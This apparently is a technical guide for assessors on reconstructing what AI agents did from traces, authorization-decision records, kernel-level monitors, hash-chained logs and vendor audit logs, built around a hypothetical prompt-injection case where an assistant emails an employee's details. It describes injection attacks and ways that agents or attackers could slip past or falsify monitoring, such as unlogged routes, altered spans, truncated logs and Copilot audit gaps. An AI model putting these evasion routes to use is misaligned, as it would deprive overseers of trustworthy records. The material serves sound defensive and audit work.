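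A small live deployment, with about 70,000 events, measured only overhead. The gateway increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, a typical investigative query needed 6 to 14 steps without the gateway and 1 to 3 with it. The study did not measure how often delegations overlap in real companies.

### What the gateway cannot see

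The gateway records nothing about a tool that an agent reaches by another route, for example with a login key stored in its own files. Mishra and Sharad argue that such gaps are detectable because a tool on the operator's list will have produced no events, but the agent may not have needed that tool. If network rules force all traffic through the gateway, a lack of events is stronger evidence that the tool was not used, because any attempt to bypass the gateway can then raise an alert.

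The gateway's record also doesn't show whether the user intended an action. If planted text leads an agent to share a file, the gateway correctly records that the agent acted under the user's delegation, even if the user didn't want the file shared. The gateway doesn't have to inspect prompts or the contents of calls, so its record may lack the text that would show why the agent acted.

A user can also split a suspicious job into many small delegations that each look harmless. An investigator can still group events by user, and an unusual number of short delegations is a warning sign. An attacker who controls the gateway can falsify these records, so Mishra and Sharad assume that the operator protects the gateway and its logs separately.

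### The authorization decision as a record

A delegation identifier shows which grant an agent acted under, but not whether any software checked that the grant covered the action. Evidence of that check requires a record of the authorization decision that lists the parties, the action, the resource, the rule, the outcome and the time.

Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes such a record for gateways that handle agents' tool calls. Microsoft's agent tracing library has a similar record for guardrails, though many of its fields are optional.

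| Part of the decision | Kubernetes proposal | Microsoft's guardrail span |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | `user.id` and `agent.id`, passed in baggage | Agent required, user optional |
| Action | The tool's name, on the parent span | The type of content checked, such as a tool call |
| Resource | No dedicated field | An optional target identifier |
| Rule | `security_rule.name` and the name of the rule set | Policy identifier, name and version |
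| Outcome | `event.action` and `event.outcome` | Allow or deny, with an optional reason and code |
| Time | The span's start and end | The span's start and end |

The policy version is useful when the operator has since changed the rule. Microsoft's record can also include a hash of the input, so an assessor who has the email's text and knows the hash method can confirm that the guardrail examined the same text.

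A guardrail can allow an action without checking whether the user was authorized to take it. In one of the Kubernetes examples, an agent tries to email a social security number and a card number, and the gateway blocks the message because of its content. The guardrail would have allowed the email if it had contained neither number, but that would not have shown that the user had permission to send it.

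The Kubernetes proposal records the gateway's action and the success of its check in separate fields. `event.action` is "allow" or "deny", and `event.outcome` shows whether the check itself worked. If a call is denied with the outcome "success", the check worked and the gateway refused the call. An "allow" with the outcome "failure" needs immediate attention, because the check broke and the gateway let the call through anyway.

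An assessor should read the decision on the authorization span, because other fields in the same trace can be misleading. In another Kubernetes example, a gateway refuses an agent's attempt to delete a customer's data, but the agent's own tool span still has the status OK. The audit span has `audit.event.outcome` set to "failure", although the check worked.

These designs are not settled. In March 2026, Kubernetes' *All Proposals by Status* listed the tracing proposal as Provisional, which Kubernetes defines as agreement on the goals but not on the implementation details. A companion proposal, under which a gateway would deny every tool call that no rule allows, was also Provisional. Kubernetes describes a prototype of this companion proposal and warns against using it in production. OpenTelemetry's proposed guardrail span, `apply_guardrail`, dates from December 2025 and was still a draft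 in May 2026. Microsoft already provides a similar span, but many other applications will have no standard decision fields, so an assessor will have to ask for the logs of the gateway or access-control service.

### Telling "allowed" from "never checked"

If a system records only denials, an allowed call looks the same as an unchecked one. The Kubernetes proposal avoids this by recording the deciding rule for allowed calls as well as denied ones. When no rule allows a call, the gateway records a rule named `default-deny` and marks it as built-in behaviour.

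NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes how NeMo Guardrails, a library that checks text entering or leaving a model, records its checks. In the library's early-release IORails engine, every check that runs leaves a span, with `rail.stop` set to true if the check blocked the request. If the span lacks that attribute and its status isn't Error, the request passed the check. If the whole span is missing, the check may never have run. The library's default engine builds its spans only after a request has finished, so a crash partway through might leave no record of checks that did run.

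When a trace has no decision record, the framework's defaults can suggest the more likely explanation. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the user is allowed to make a particular call with particular arguments.

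In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a simulated model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call because the tool existed and the account name had the right format. ScopeGate, a separate control, blocked the same call because its list of approved accounts contained only the merchant's own. The operator supplied the list, and the model could not change it.

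Dantuluri and Sundi reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, which they tested, and about CrewAI and AutoGen, whose code they inspected. They work for a company that sells access controls for agents, and Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, but anyone can check the frameworks' code. These findings concern defaults, and a developer may have added a check inside a tool or at a gateway. If the operator can't point to one, the more likely explanation is that no check was made.

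An assessor can get better evidence by making two harmless test calls, one that the policy clearly permits and one that it clearly forbids.

| Permitted call | Forbidden call | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, with an "allow" record | Refused, with a "deny" record | Checks run and leave records. A missing record elsewhere suggests that a call avoided the check |
| Runs, with no record | Refused, with a "deny" record | The system records only denials. A call without a record may have passed a check or avoided it |
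| Runs, with no record | Refused, with no record | A check exists but leaves no record in the trace |
| Runs, with no record | Runs, with no record | No software enforces this rule on this route |

The test calls should use the same tool and route as the call under investigation, because an application may check emails but not database queries.

### What these fields add to the Alder email

Without a record of the delegation or the decision, an assessor can report that the application appears to have sent the employee's details to an unknown address, but cannot determine whose permissions the mail provider evaluated or whether the recipient was checked.

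A token exchange that used both tokens would establish whose authority the assistant presented to the provider. A delegation identifier would add little, since all five spans are already in one trace and belong to one simple request. The identifier would matter if a separate mail agent had sent the message hours later.

The decision record would add the most, because each possible record points to a different fault.

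| Decision record for the email | What the assessor can conclude | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, and the check succeeded | The operator's rule permitted this email | The rule, which may let the assistant write to any address |
| Allow, and the check failed | The application sent the email after its check broke | The error handling |
| Deny, but the mail server delivered the message | The application ignored the refusal or sent the message by another route | The enforcement of decisions |
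| None, although test emails leave a record | This email probably avoided the check | The route the call took |
| None, and test emails leave no record either | The trace can't show whether a check ran | The code and a forbidden test call |

A correct "allow" would still not show that the employee wanted the email. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the structure that shows who passed authority to whom separate from the one that shows where content came from. The email looks legitimate in the authority structure, because an Alder employee delegated to an assistant that was allowed to send mail. The problem appears in the content structure, where the recipient's address is traced to a Birch document. The rule should have taken into account where the address came from, and the assessor should not attribute the email to the employee just because the token names them.

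## When a trace is incomplete or false

Wong and Chen (2026) warn in *ExecWeave* that missing events do not prove that nothing happened. If an assessor finds no authorization record for the Alder email, a check may still have run without leaving a record. Similarly, the assistant may have sent the email even if the trace contains no email span.

### How much a missing span proves

The strength of the inference depends on the miss rate, *m*, which is the share of occurrences of a step that leave no span. If a step that never happened also never leaves a span, then:

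odds that the step happened, given no span = odds beforehand × *m*

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or didn't send an email. If the instrumentation misses 2% of sent emails, a missing span lowers the odds that the assistant sent one from even to 1:50. If it misses 90%, the odds barely change.

Several kinds of gap raise the miss rate or hide part of a step. An assessor can look for each with a harmless test.

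| Cause | What is missing | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code without instrumentation | The span for one kind of step | Perform the step on purpose and look for its span |
| Child processes | The actions of a script that a tool started | Have a tool start a script that writes a known file |
| Sampling | Whole traces | Ask for the sampling rate, and compare the web server's request count with the number of traces |
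| Truncation | The end of a long text | Put a random string at the end of a long test document |
| Content capture switched off | Prompts, arguments and results | Put a random string in a prompt and search the trace store for it |
| Lost links between services | The connection between two sets of spans | Send one request through both services and compare trace identifiers |
| Delayed jobs | Work done after the request ended | Schedule a harmless job and look for a link to the request that created it |
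| Failed writes | Single entries, under load | Send many numbered requests at once and look for missing numbers |

Sampling usually removes a whole trace, so it rarely explains why one span is missing when others from the same request are present. It can also make checks based on test requests unreliable. If the operator keeps one trace in ten at random, a single test request will probably leave no stored trace, and the chance that 30 test requests all leave none is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Asking the operator to keep every trace during the assessment is simpler than sending many test requests.

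Some gaps in a trace come from how developers instrument the application. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a design in which developers annotate a small number of workflow boundaries by hand, so steps elsewhere may leave no span. Traces can also include a preview and a hash of each prompt, but both fields are optional, and a trace with only the hash doesn't contain the prompt's text.

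If a record loses its link to a trace, it still exists, but a search by trace identifier won't find it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an IT operations system in which five agents each write their own log. The agents don't pass trace context to one another, so an investigator has to join the logs to follow a request.

### Measuring coverage with known actions

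Wong and Chen's experiment shows how to measure a collector's miss rate. ExecWeave combines an agent's own trace with a record of activity on the machine, and one of its collectors takes a snapshot of running processes at fixed intervals. Wong and Chen started a short-lived program 30 times for each combination of program run time and snapshot interval. The test software separately recorded every start, so they knew what the collector should have found.

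| Typical running time of the program | Snapshot interval | Starts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

An assessor who tested this collector only with a half-second program would have found perfect coverage and missed the problem with shorter programs. The test action should therefore resemble the action under investigation. Even with 30 out of 30 actions recorded, the 95% confidence interval for the recording rate runs from 88.6% to 100%. At the lower end of that range, a missing record would only reduce even odds that the action occurred to about 1 to 9.

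A trace can also lose records when the system is under load. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured an audit log that several programs wrote to at once. The log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning unless it counted them separately. A coverage check with one test user on a quiet system would probably have found no losses.

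Missing records can also lead assessors to blame the wrong process. ExecWeave can link a tool call to a process on the machine if exactly one recorded process fits. When Wong and Chen removed the correct process from the data and left one similar process, the software could link the call to the wrong one. Assessors who match records by hand can make the same mistake, so when they choose a process because it is the only recorded one that fits, they should report the match as an inference.

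### Recording in the operating system

Recording events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can fill some of these gaps, because programs have to go through it to start other programs, open files or make network connections. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator run small monitoring programs inside the kernel when such events occur. The kernel checks each monitoring program for unsafe behaviour before loading it. The application's developers don't have to add any code.

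AgentSight, the system by Zheng and colleagues, reads the model's prompts and responses inside the machine's encryption library, where the text isn't encrypted. It also records the processes that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and their use of files and the network. It uses three clues to link these events to the model's output:

- The process descends from the agent.
- The event came shortly after a model response. The time window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
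- The event's arguments, such as a file name or web address, match text in the response.

A second language model then checks the linked record for suspicious behaviour. In the trial where hidden web text led a coding agent to send out a file of user accounts, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged an attack. In two other trials, AgentSight revealed an agent repeating the same failed search and six coding agents delaying one another by locking files. The trials show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses a link or makes a wrong one.

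Delayed jobs are difficult for a method that relies on process ancestry and timing, because if an agent schedules a script and exits, the operating system's scheduler starts the script later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each exchange with the model a label. The label passes to processes the agent starts, to files those processes write, and to any program that later opens the files.

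Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled script that later opened a network connection to an attacker. In the second, an agent saved a malicious instruction in a file, and a later session read the file and ran a command that its user hadn't requested. AgentLoupe traced both actions to the exchanges that had produced the files. They argue that AgentSight could not have done this, which follows from its design, but they have left a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

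*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and ordinary files, and doesn't record the model's text. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark to its child processes, to files they write and to processes that read those files. When a marked child process ends, its parent is marked too, even if the parent never used the child's output. This keeps short-lived helper processes connected to the agent but also creates some false links.

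In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine later read. A Langfuse trace recorded the agent's own steps but nothing from the monitoring script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types. Cui and colleagues wrote the scenario in advance to exercise their rules, so the result shows that the software applies the rules reliably, but not how many real attacks it would reveal. Agent-Warden's marks on files can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

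| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Model traffic, processes, files, network activity | Model traffic, processes, files, network activity | Processes and ordinary files |
| Link to the model's output | Process ancestry, timing and matching text | A label for each exchange | None, only a link to the agent's process |
| Tests | Three case studies | Two case studies | One scenario, run 120 times |
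| Result | Revealed all three behaviours | Traced both attacks to their origin | Complete chain in every run |
| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

The overheads come from different tasks and machines. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own three tasks and measured an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5%, so AgentLoupe's labels add some overhead. Other kinds of system monitoring can add far more. ExecWeave's snapshot collector increased median running time by 62% to 409% on workloads that used many files and short processes.

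### What kernel records leave out

A kernel record doesn't give the reason for an action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same file deletion may follow a user's request or a poisoned document. AgentSight and AgentLoupe help by capturing the surrounding prompts, but finding a planted instruction in a prompt doesn't prove that it caused the action.

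Kernel records also cover only the machine that produced them. If an agent uses a hosted model or a tool on another company's server, the local kernel can record the connection but not what that server does.

Suppose the document store and the mail provider in the Alder case both run on other machines. A kernel record from the assistant's server could show connections to both, but without the application's own records, it would not identify `doc-5521` as the retrieved document or show whether the provider delivered the email. If a single server process handles Alder's and Birch's requests at the same time, the kernel events alone might not show which user's request led to a connection.

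### Diagnosis from partial traces

An incomplete trace can show that something went wrong but not where it started. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured the difference between detecting a fault and locating its source, using 312 artificial runs in which agents had to update one record. In 216 runs, one component selected a valid reference to the wrong record. Later steps followed the reference correctly and updated the wrong record, and a final check reported the mismatch. Zhu and Pu gave five language models versions of each trace with different fields removed, and tested whether the models could tell if the run contained a fault and which step introduced it.

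| Version of the trace | Fault detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Only fields with a direct OpenTelemetry equivalent | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| All steps, with their text redacted | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |

With the OpenTelemetry version, 99% of the models' answers on faulty runs named the step that updated the wrong record instead of the earlier step that selected it. That version had a deliberately narrow set of fields. An operator who also records full messages might keep the faulty decision in the trace, so the 0.5% result applies to sparse traces and not to every use of OpenTelemetry.

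Zhu and Pu also made pairs of traces that looked identical to the model but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Telling the models to rule out alternative origins before answering reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference to the other two models. An assessor who uses a model to read traces should therefore first test it on a trace whose origin can't be determined.

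Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied failures that arose without deliberate faults. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each. One method used a language model that could look up parts of the trace as needed:

| Available trace | Correct component | Correct step |
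|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or descriptions of the system | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, a relative increase from 17% to 30%. Most of that increase depends on recording each component's input, which matters for prompt injection because the planted instruction is part of that input. Even with the full trace, the method identified the wrong step in about 70% of cases. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy only to 33%.

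Some of these results also apply to security findings. If a planted instruction and an ordinary mistake would leave identical fields in the trace, an assessor cannot tell from those fields alone which one occurred. A sparse trace is therefore a weak basis for stating the cause of an attack.

The high detection scores don't apply to the Alder case, because Zhu and Pu's faulty runs ended with a failed check, whereas the Alder employee received a correct answer and all five spans had the status Unset. An attacker may also plant text that misleads whoever reads the trace, which an accidental fault would not do.

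*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a test closer to security work, using 240 artificial runs. Half of the runs had a fault, such as a planted instruction, a reused approval or a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
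| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia's records add the source of each piece of text, the approval behind each action and the changes made when an agent shortens its history. With the full records, 98.3% of faults were traced to the correct step. That is probably close to a best case, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records. The comparison between fields is more useful, and it shows that the share fell to 48.3% without the fields that track where text came from and went.

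### Who could have changed the record

A trace may also contain false entries or be missing entries that someone removed. An assessor should therefore find out which program wrote each record and whether the component under test could change it. Instrumentation often runs inside the application, so an attacker who controls the application might be able to alter a span before it reaches the trace store. Anyone with permission to edit the store could alter it afterwards.

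An attacker may not need access to the log to mislead a check. Shah and Kathrotia cite an earlier study of a simple check that relied on the text itself to identify where the text came from. One planted line made the check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to link each result to the tool call that produced it and ignore any source stated in the text.

Many audit logs use a hash chain to reveal later changes. Each entry has a hash that depends on its own content and on the previous hash:

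*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, its stored hash no longer matches its contents. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

A hash chain gives little protection if the person who changes an entry can also recalculate every later hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, adds that an attacker could delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. Removing only the latest entries also leaves a valid chain. *AuthGuard-R* therefore periodically signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate trusted service. If this happens hourly, an attacker could remove up to an hour of recent entries without immediate detection.

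A digital signature shows that whoever signed the record had a particular secret key. If the application holds the key, an attacker who controls the application may be able to sign false entries. An assessor should ask where the operator keeps the key and who holds the deposited hashes.

### What a second record adds

Hashes and signatures cannot restore an event that was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

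*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an agent's own log is not enough to confirm a claim such as "a person approves every external email". The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are the same in both histories, so nobody who has only the log can confirm the claim.

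A single authenticated email is enough to refute the claim if a complete approval log contains no approval for it. An assessor can therefore report a violation from a partial trace, but a clean result requires evidence that no relevant action went unrecorded.

Evidence that a trace is incomplete or false can come from a separate recorder, such as a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking each record for entries missing from the other. An email that appears only in the gateway's log points to a gap in the agent's log, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent.

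Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The assessor can report the mismatch but needs another record, such as one identifying the program that contacted the gateway, before blaming the agent.

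Zhao and colleagues also cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint that tested 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' argument, because a hash chain computed over false entries is still consistent.

The second record has to be independent of the application's reports. If the gateway copied its entries from those reports, agreement between the two logs would add no evidence. A vendor's audit log can serve as the second record, although it may also have gaps.

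An accurate, signed record can still give a false impression of what happened. For example, signing the Alder email span would preserve the word "sent" even if the email function had sent nothing.

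## What vendor audit logs show about hosted assistants

A hosted assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs on its vendor's servers. A company that buys one usually can't read its traces. The company gets an audit log instead, and the vendor decides what goes into it.

### How an audit log differs from a trace

Suppose a company called Alder buys a hosted assistant for its staff. An employee asks about next year's budget, and the assistant reads a salary file and posts a summary to a chat channel. An engineer at the vendor would use the trace to find out how the assistant got from the question to the summary. Alder's compliance officer wants to know only who opened the salary file and when, and vendors design audit logs to answer questions of that kind. An entry might name the employee, the assistant, the file and the time, but leave out the search query, the text the model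 received and the order of the steps.

The vendor of a hosted assistant chooses which events and fields its audit log records and can change them later, whereas a company that runs its own application can add instrumentation and switch on content capture. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, log entries about files in its assistant, Claude, stopped including file names on 24 September 2026, and older entries no longer include them either. A customer can look up a name by the file's identifier unless someone has deleted the file.

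Audit entries may also arrive late. Anthropic makes most of its entries available within a minute, but Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) allowed 24 hours for Microsoft 365 entries to appear, treating that as the standard delay. A tester who searches the Microsoft 365 log an hour after a test could mistake a late entry for a missing one.

### Why a customer usually has only the log

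The model, the searches and many of the tools run on the vendor's servers, so a customer can't instrument them. The vendor may be unwilling to share its traces, because they can contain other customers' data and details of how the product works. A customer testing the assistant therefore has only an endpoint test and whatever the vendor puts in the audit log.

There are exceptions. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns, in OpenTelemetry format, the spans of one session with the company's agent product, Agentforce. Anthropic can send customers OpenTelemetry events from its agent Cowork, but only after an administrator sets a destination.

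According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the OpenTelemetry events from Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code contain shortened summaries of tool arguments and, by default, only details such as the size of tool results and whether the tool succeeded. The transcripts that Anthropic keeps for compliance contain the text of both the arguments and the results. However, they lack the events' token counts, costs and details of the user's machine, so a tester should ask for both records.

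### What the vendors record

Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal, holds a `CopilotInteraction` record for each exchange with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The record includes the user, the time and the resources that Copilot accessed to produce the answer. For each resource, it can include the name, location and sensitivity label, the action taken (such as read or modify) and whether the action succeeded. Another field marks resources in which Microsoft detected a planted instruction. If that field is false, the detector found no such instruction, but it may have missed one.

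The audit record lists the plugins Copilot used but not the arguments it sent them, so a tester can see that Copilot searched the web but not what it searched for. The record includes policy details when a policy blocked or restricted an access. The documentation doesn't mention such details for successful reads, so the record may not show whether a successful read was checked at all.

The record contains an identifier for each prompt and answer, but not the text. According to Microsoft, readers can view the text in activity explorer, a separate Purview tool, but this requires the right permissions and policies.

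OpenAI gives ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers an append-only log with much more content. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, published a list of the log's fields in September 2026. They include the text of prompts and answers, the tools used, and the requests and replies of connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. One sample entry records a user's search of a Slack channel, including the exact query and a limit of 20 results. Entries for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also include tool arguments and the decision to approve or deny a suggested tool call.

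Elastic copies some of this content into `gen_ai` fields, but the sample entries have no trace or span identifiers, so a tester has to connect them through conversation, turn and call identifiers.

OpenAI keeps the log for 30 days, so an assessor who arrives two months after an incident depends on the customer's own copies, which may have a gap. OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and scheduled the old one for removal on 5 June. A customer that didn't move its export to the new system in time may have stopped collecting conversations without noticing.

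Anthropic offers Claude Enterprise customers several records. The narrowest is a downloadable file of the last 180 days of events, with chats and projects identified by number, without titles or content. Anthropic's *Compliance API* recommends a programming interface instead for regular use. The interface provides an Activity Feed of events such as logins, file uploads and new chats, and separate access to the text of chats and agent sessions.

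The session transcripts are the closest to an execution trace, because they contain prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results in order. They omit the system prompt and tool definitions, so an instruction planted in a tool's description would not appear. For sessions on a user's own machine, Anthropic reconstructs the transcript from the requests that reached its servers. If Claude asks to run a command that deletes files, the transcript contains the command and the reported result, but no independent record of whether the files were deleted.

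These transcripts also label some text whose origin is uncertain. The program on the user's machine sends the earlier conversation along with a request, and a modified program could insert an answer that Claude never gave. If Anthropic can't match an answer in that history to one it captured, it marks the answer `client_asserted`. An assessor should not treat such an answer as Claude's without further evidence.

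Some usage never appears in the transcripts. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists, among other gaps, Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock or use a key from Anthropic's developer console. An employee's sessions could therefore be missing from the transcripts because of how the employee connected.

The vendors' records compare as follows. Where Claude's records differ from one another, the table names the one that holds the information.

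| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Identifier only | Yes | Chats and session transcripts |
| Answer text | Identifier only | Yes | Chats and session transcripts |
| Files accessed | Name, location and sensitivity label | Where connector requests or results show them | Activity Feed: identifiers. Transcripts: text that tools read |
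| Tool or connector calls | Plugin names and versions | Yes | Transcripts |
| Arguments | No | For connectors and Codex | Transcripts, cut at 10,000 bytes unless the reader requests more |
| Access decisions | Blocks and restrictions | Approvals and denials of Codex tool calls | No dedicated field in transcripts |
| Retention | No figure for Copilot; 180 days for non-Microsoft AI applications | 30 days | Activity Feed: 6 years. Chats: the customer's policy. Transcripts: 6 years by default on users' machines, no default period in the cloud |
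| Delay | Datadog allowed 24 hours | Minutes | Activity Feed: about a minute. Transcripts from users' machines: typically minutes |
| Conditions | Included in Audit (Standard), if the customer has enabled auditing | Enterprise or Edu plan | Enterprise plan, with the Compliance API enabled |
| Documentation | Undated | Mid-2026; Elastic's field list from September 2026 | For the API version of 21 October 2026 |

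The delay for ChatGPT comes from a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024).

According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only a Claude Enterprise customer's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, can enable the API. With few exceptions, the Activity Feed contains nothing from before that point. An assessor should therefore ask when the API was enabled before interpreting an empty result.

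### Copilot summaries without a record of the file

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, was generating audit entries to test a product and noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving a record of the access. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account for Pistachio, describes the discovery and Microsoft's response. Further tests showed that the wording of a user's request could determine whether the log recorded the access. An employee who planned to take documents to a competitor could have used Copilot to read them without leaving the usual evidence.

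Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, and Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It did not assign a CVE, a public catalogue number for a vulnerability. On 14 August, it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft first said it wouldn't issue a CVE because the fix would reach Copilot automatically and customers didn't have to do anything. It later said the reason was that the flaw was not critical. Korman accepts that this fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. Companies use these logs to investigate leaks, produce evidence in lawsuits and comply with US health-privacy law, so Korman argues that they needed to know the logs might be incomplete.

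Korman has the better argument. An automatic fix protects later entries, but a customer investigating a leak from June 2025 would still rely on a log that may have gaps. A customer unaware of this could wrongly clear an employee because no access appeared under that person's name.

The number of missing entries is unknown. Korman believes the logs of most Copilot customers were probably affected, but bases this on having found the problem by accident, not on a count. Korman credits Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity with finding and disclosing the same problem a year earlier, which suggests the gap existed for a long time. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database gives the same dates and rating, but its only report is Korman's article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

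Even when Copilot's logging works, a tester can miss a file access by searching for the wrong event. The log contains a `FileAccessed` event when a user opens a file directly in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, but a `CopilotInteraction` record when Copilot reads the file for the user. A search for everyone who saw a file has to cover both record types.

### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

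Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog Security Labs noticed that some changes to agents' settings left no entries in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged by default.

To measure the gap, they created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, published it and shared it, then compared these actions with the log. After 30 minutes, the log contained only the agent's creation and some calls to the service's API. After 24 hours, no further entries for the test had appeared, and four documented events were missing.

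| Event (all begin with `BotUpdateOperation-`) | Change that should produce it | September 2025 | October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `BotAuthUpdate` | The agent's authentication settings | Missing | Logged | Missing or occasional |
| `BotAppInsightsUpdate` | The agent's own logging, including conversations | Missing | Logged | Missing or occasional |
| `BotShare` | Who can use the agent | Missing | Logged | Logged |
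| `BotPublish` | The published version | Missing | Logged | Logged |

The gaps were more serious in combination because someone with permission to edit an agent could have extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversation. That person could have removed the agent's authentication, switched off its conversation log, published it and then questioned it anonymously from outside the company. The conversation would have left no `CopilotInteraction` record either, because Microsoft creates those only for authenticated users.

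Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed all four events by early October. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that this one worked as intended and corrected the documentation instead.

In November, Datadog found that two of the four were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, but in later tests the entries still appeared only some of the time. In March, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

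The evidence for the original gap is strong because Microsoft saw it too. The later gap is less certain and may depend on something specific to Datadog's account. Datadog sells log monitoring and has an interest in such findings, but it describes its procedure, and any Copilot Studio customer can repeat it.

Testing the log with known actions would have shown full coverage of these four events in October but would have failed in November. An assessor should therefore run the test during the assessment instead of relying on an earlier result. Datadog suggests searching the period of the original gap for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and for the creation or deletion of agents. These entries can identify who used the tool, but not who removed an agent's authentication.

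### What a log entry can support

Both cases involved missing entries, not false ones, so they cast little doubt on the entries that did appear. A Purview entry listing a read of Alder's salary file at 10:02 is good evidence that Copilot read the file for the named user at that time. The entry doesn't show that the user learned anyone's salary, because it doesn't include the text of Copilot's answer.

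The meaning of a log entry depends on the vendor's definition. In Claude's Activity Feed, `claude_file_viewed` means that an app loaded the file, possibly in the background, so ten such entries don't show that anyone read it ten times. Anthropic also attributes some of its own automatic processes to the user they affect, so the user named in an entry may not have taken the action.

The log can't prove that no other access occurred. Alder could report that the log contains three reads of the salary file in July, but not that Copilot read the file only three times, because a customer rarely has evidence that every read produces an entry. OpenAI's description of its log entries as immutable doesn't provide that evidence, because it covers only changes to existing entries.

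Anthropic recommends noting the starting point, the last identifier and the number of records for exports from the Activity Feed. These details help show that the customer downloaded everything the feed returned, but they don't show that Anthropic recorded everything that happened.

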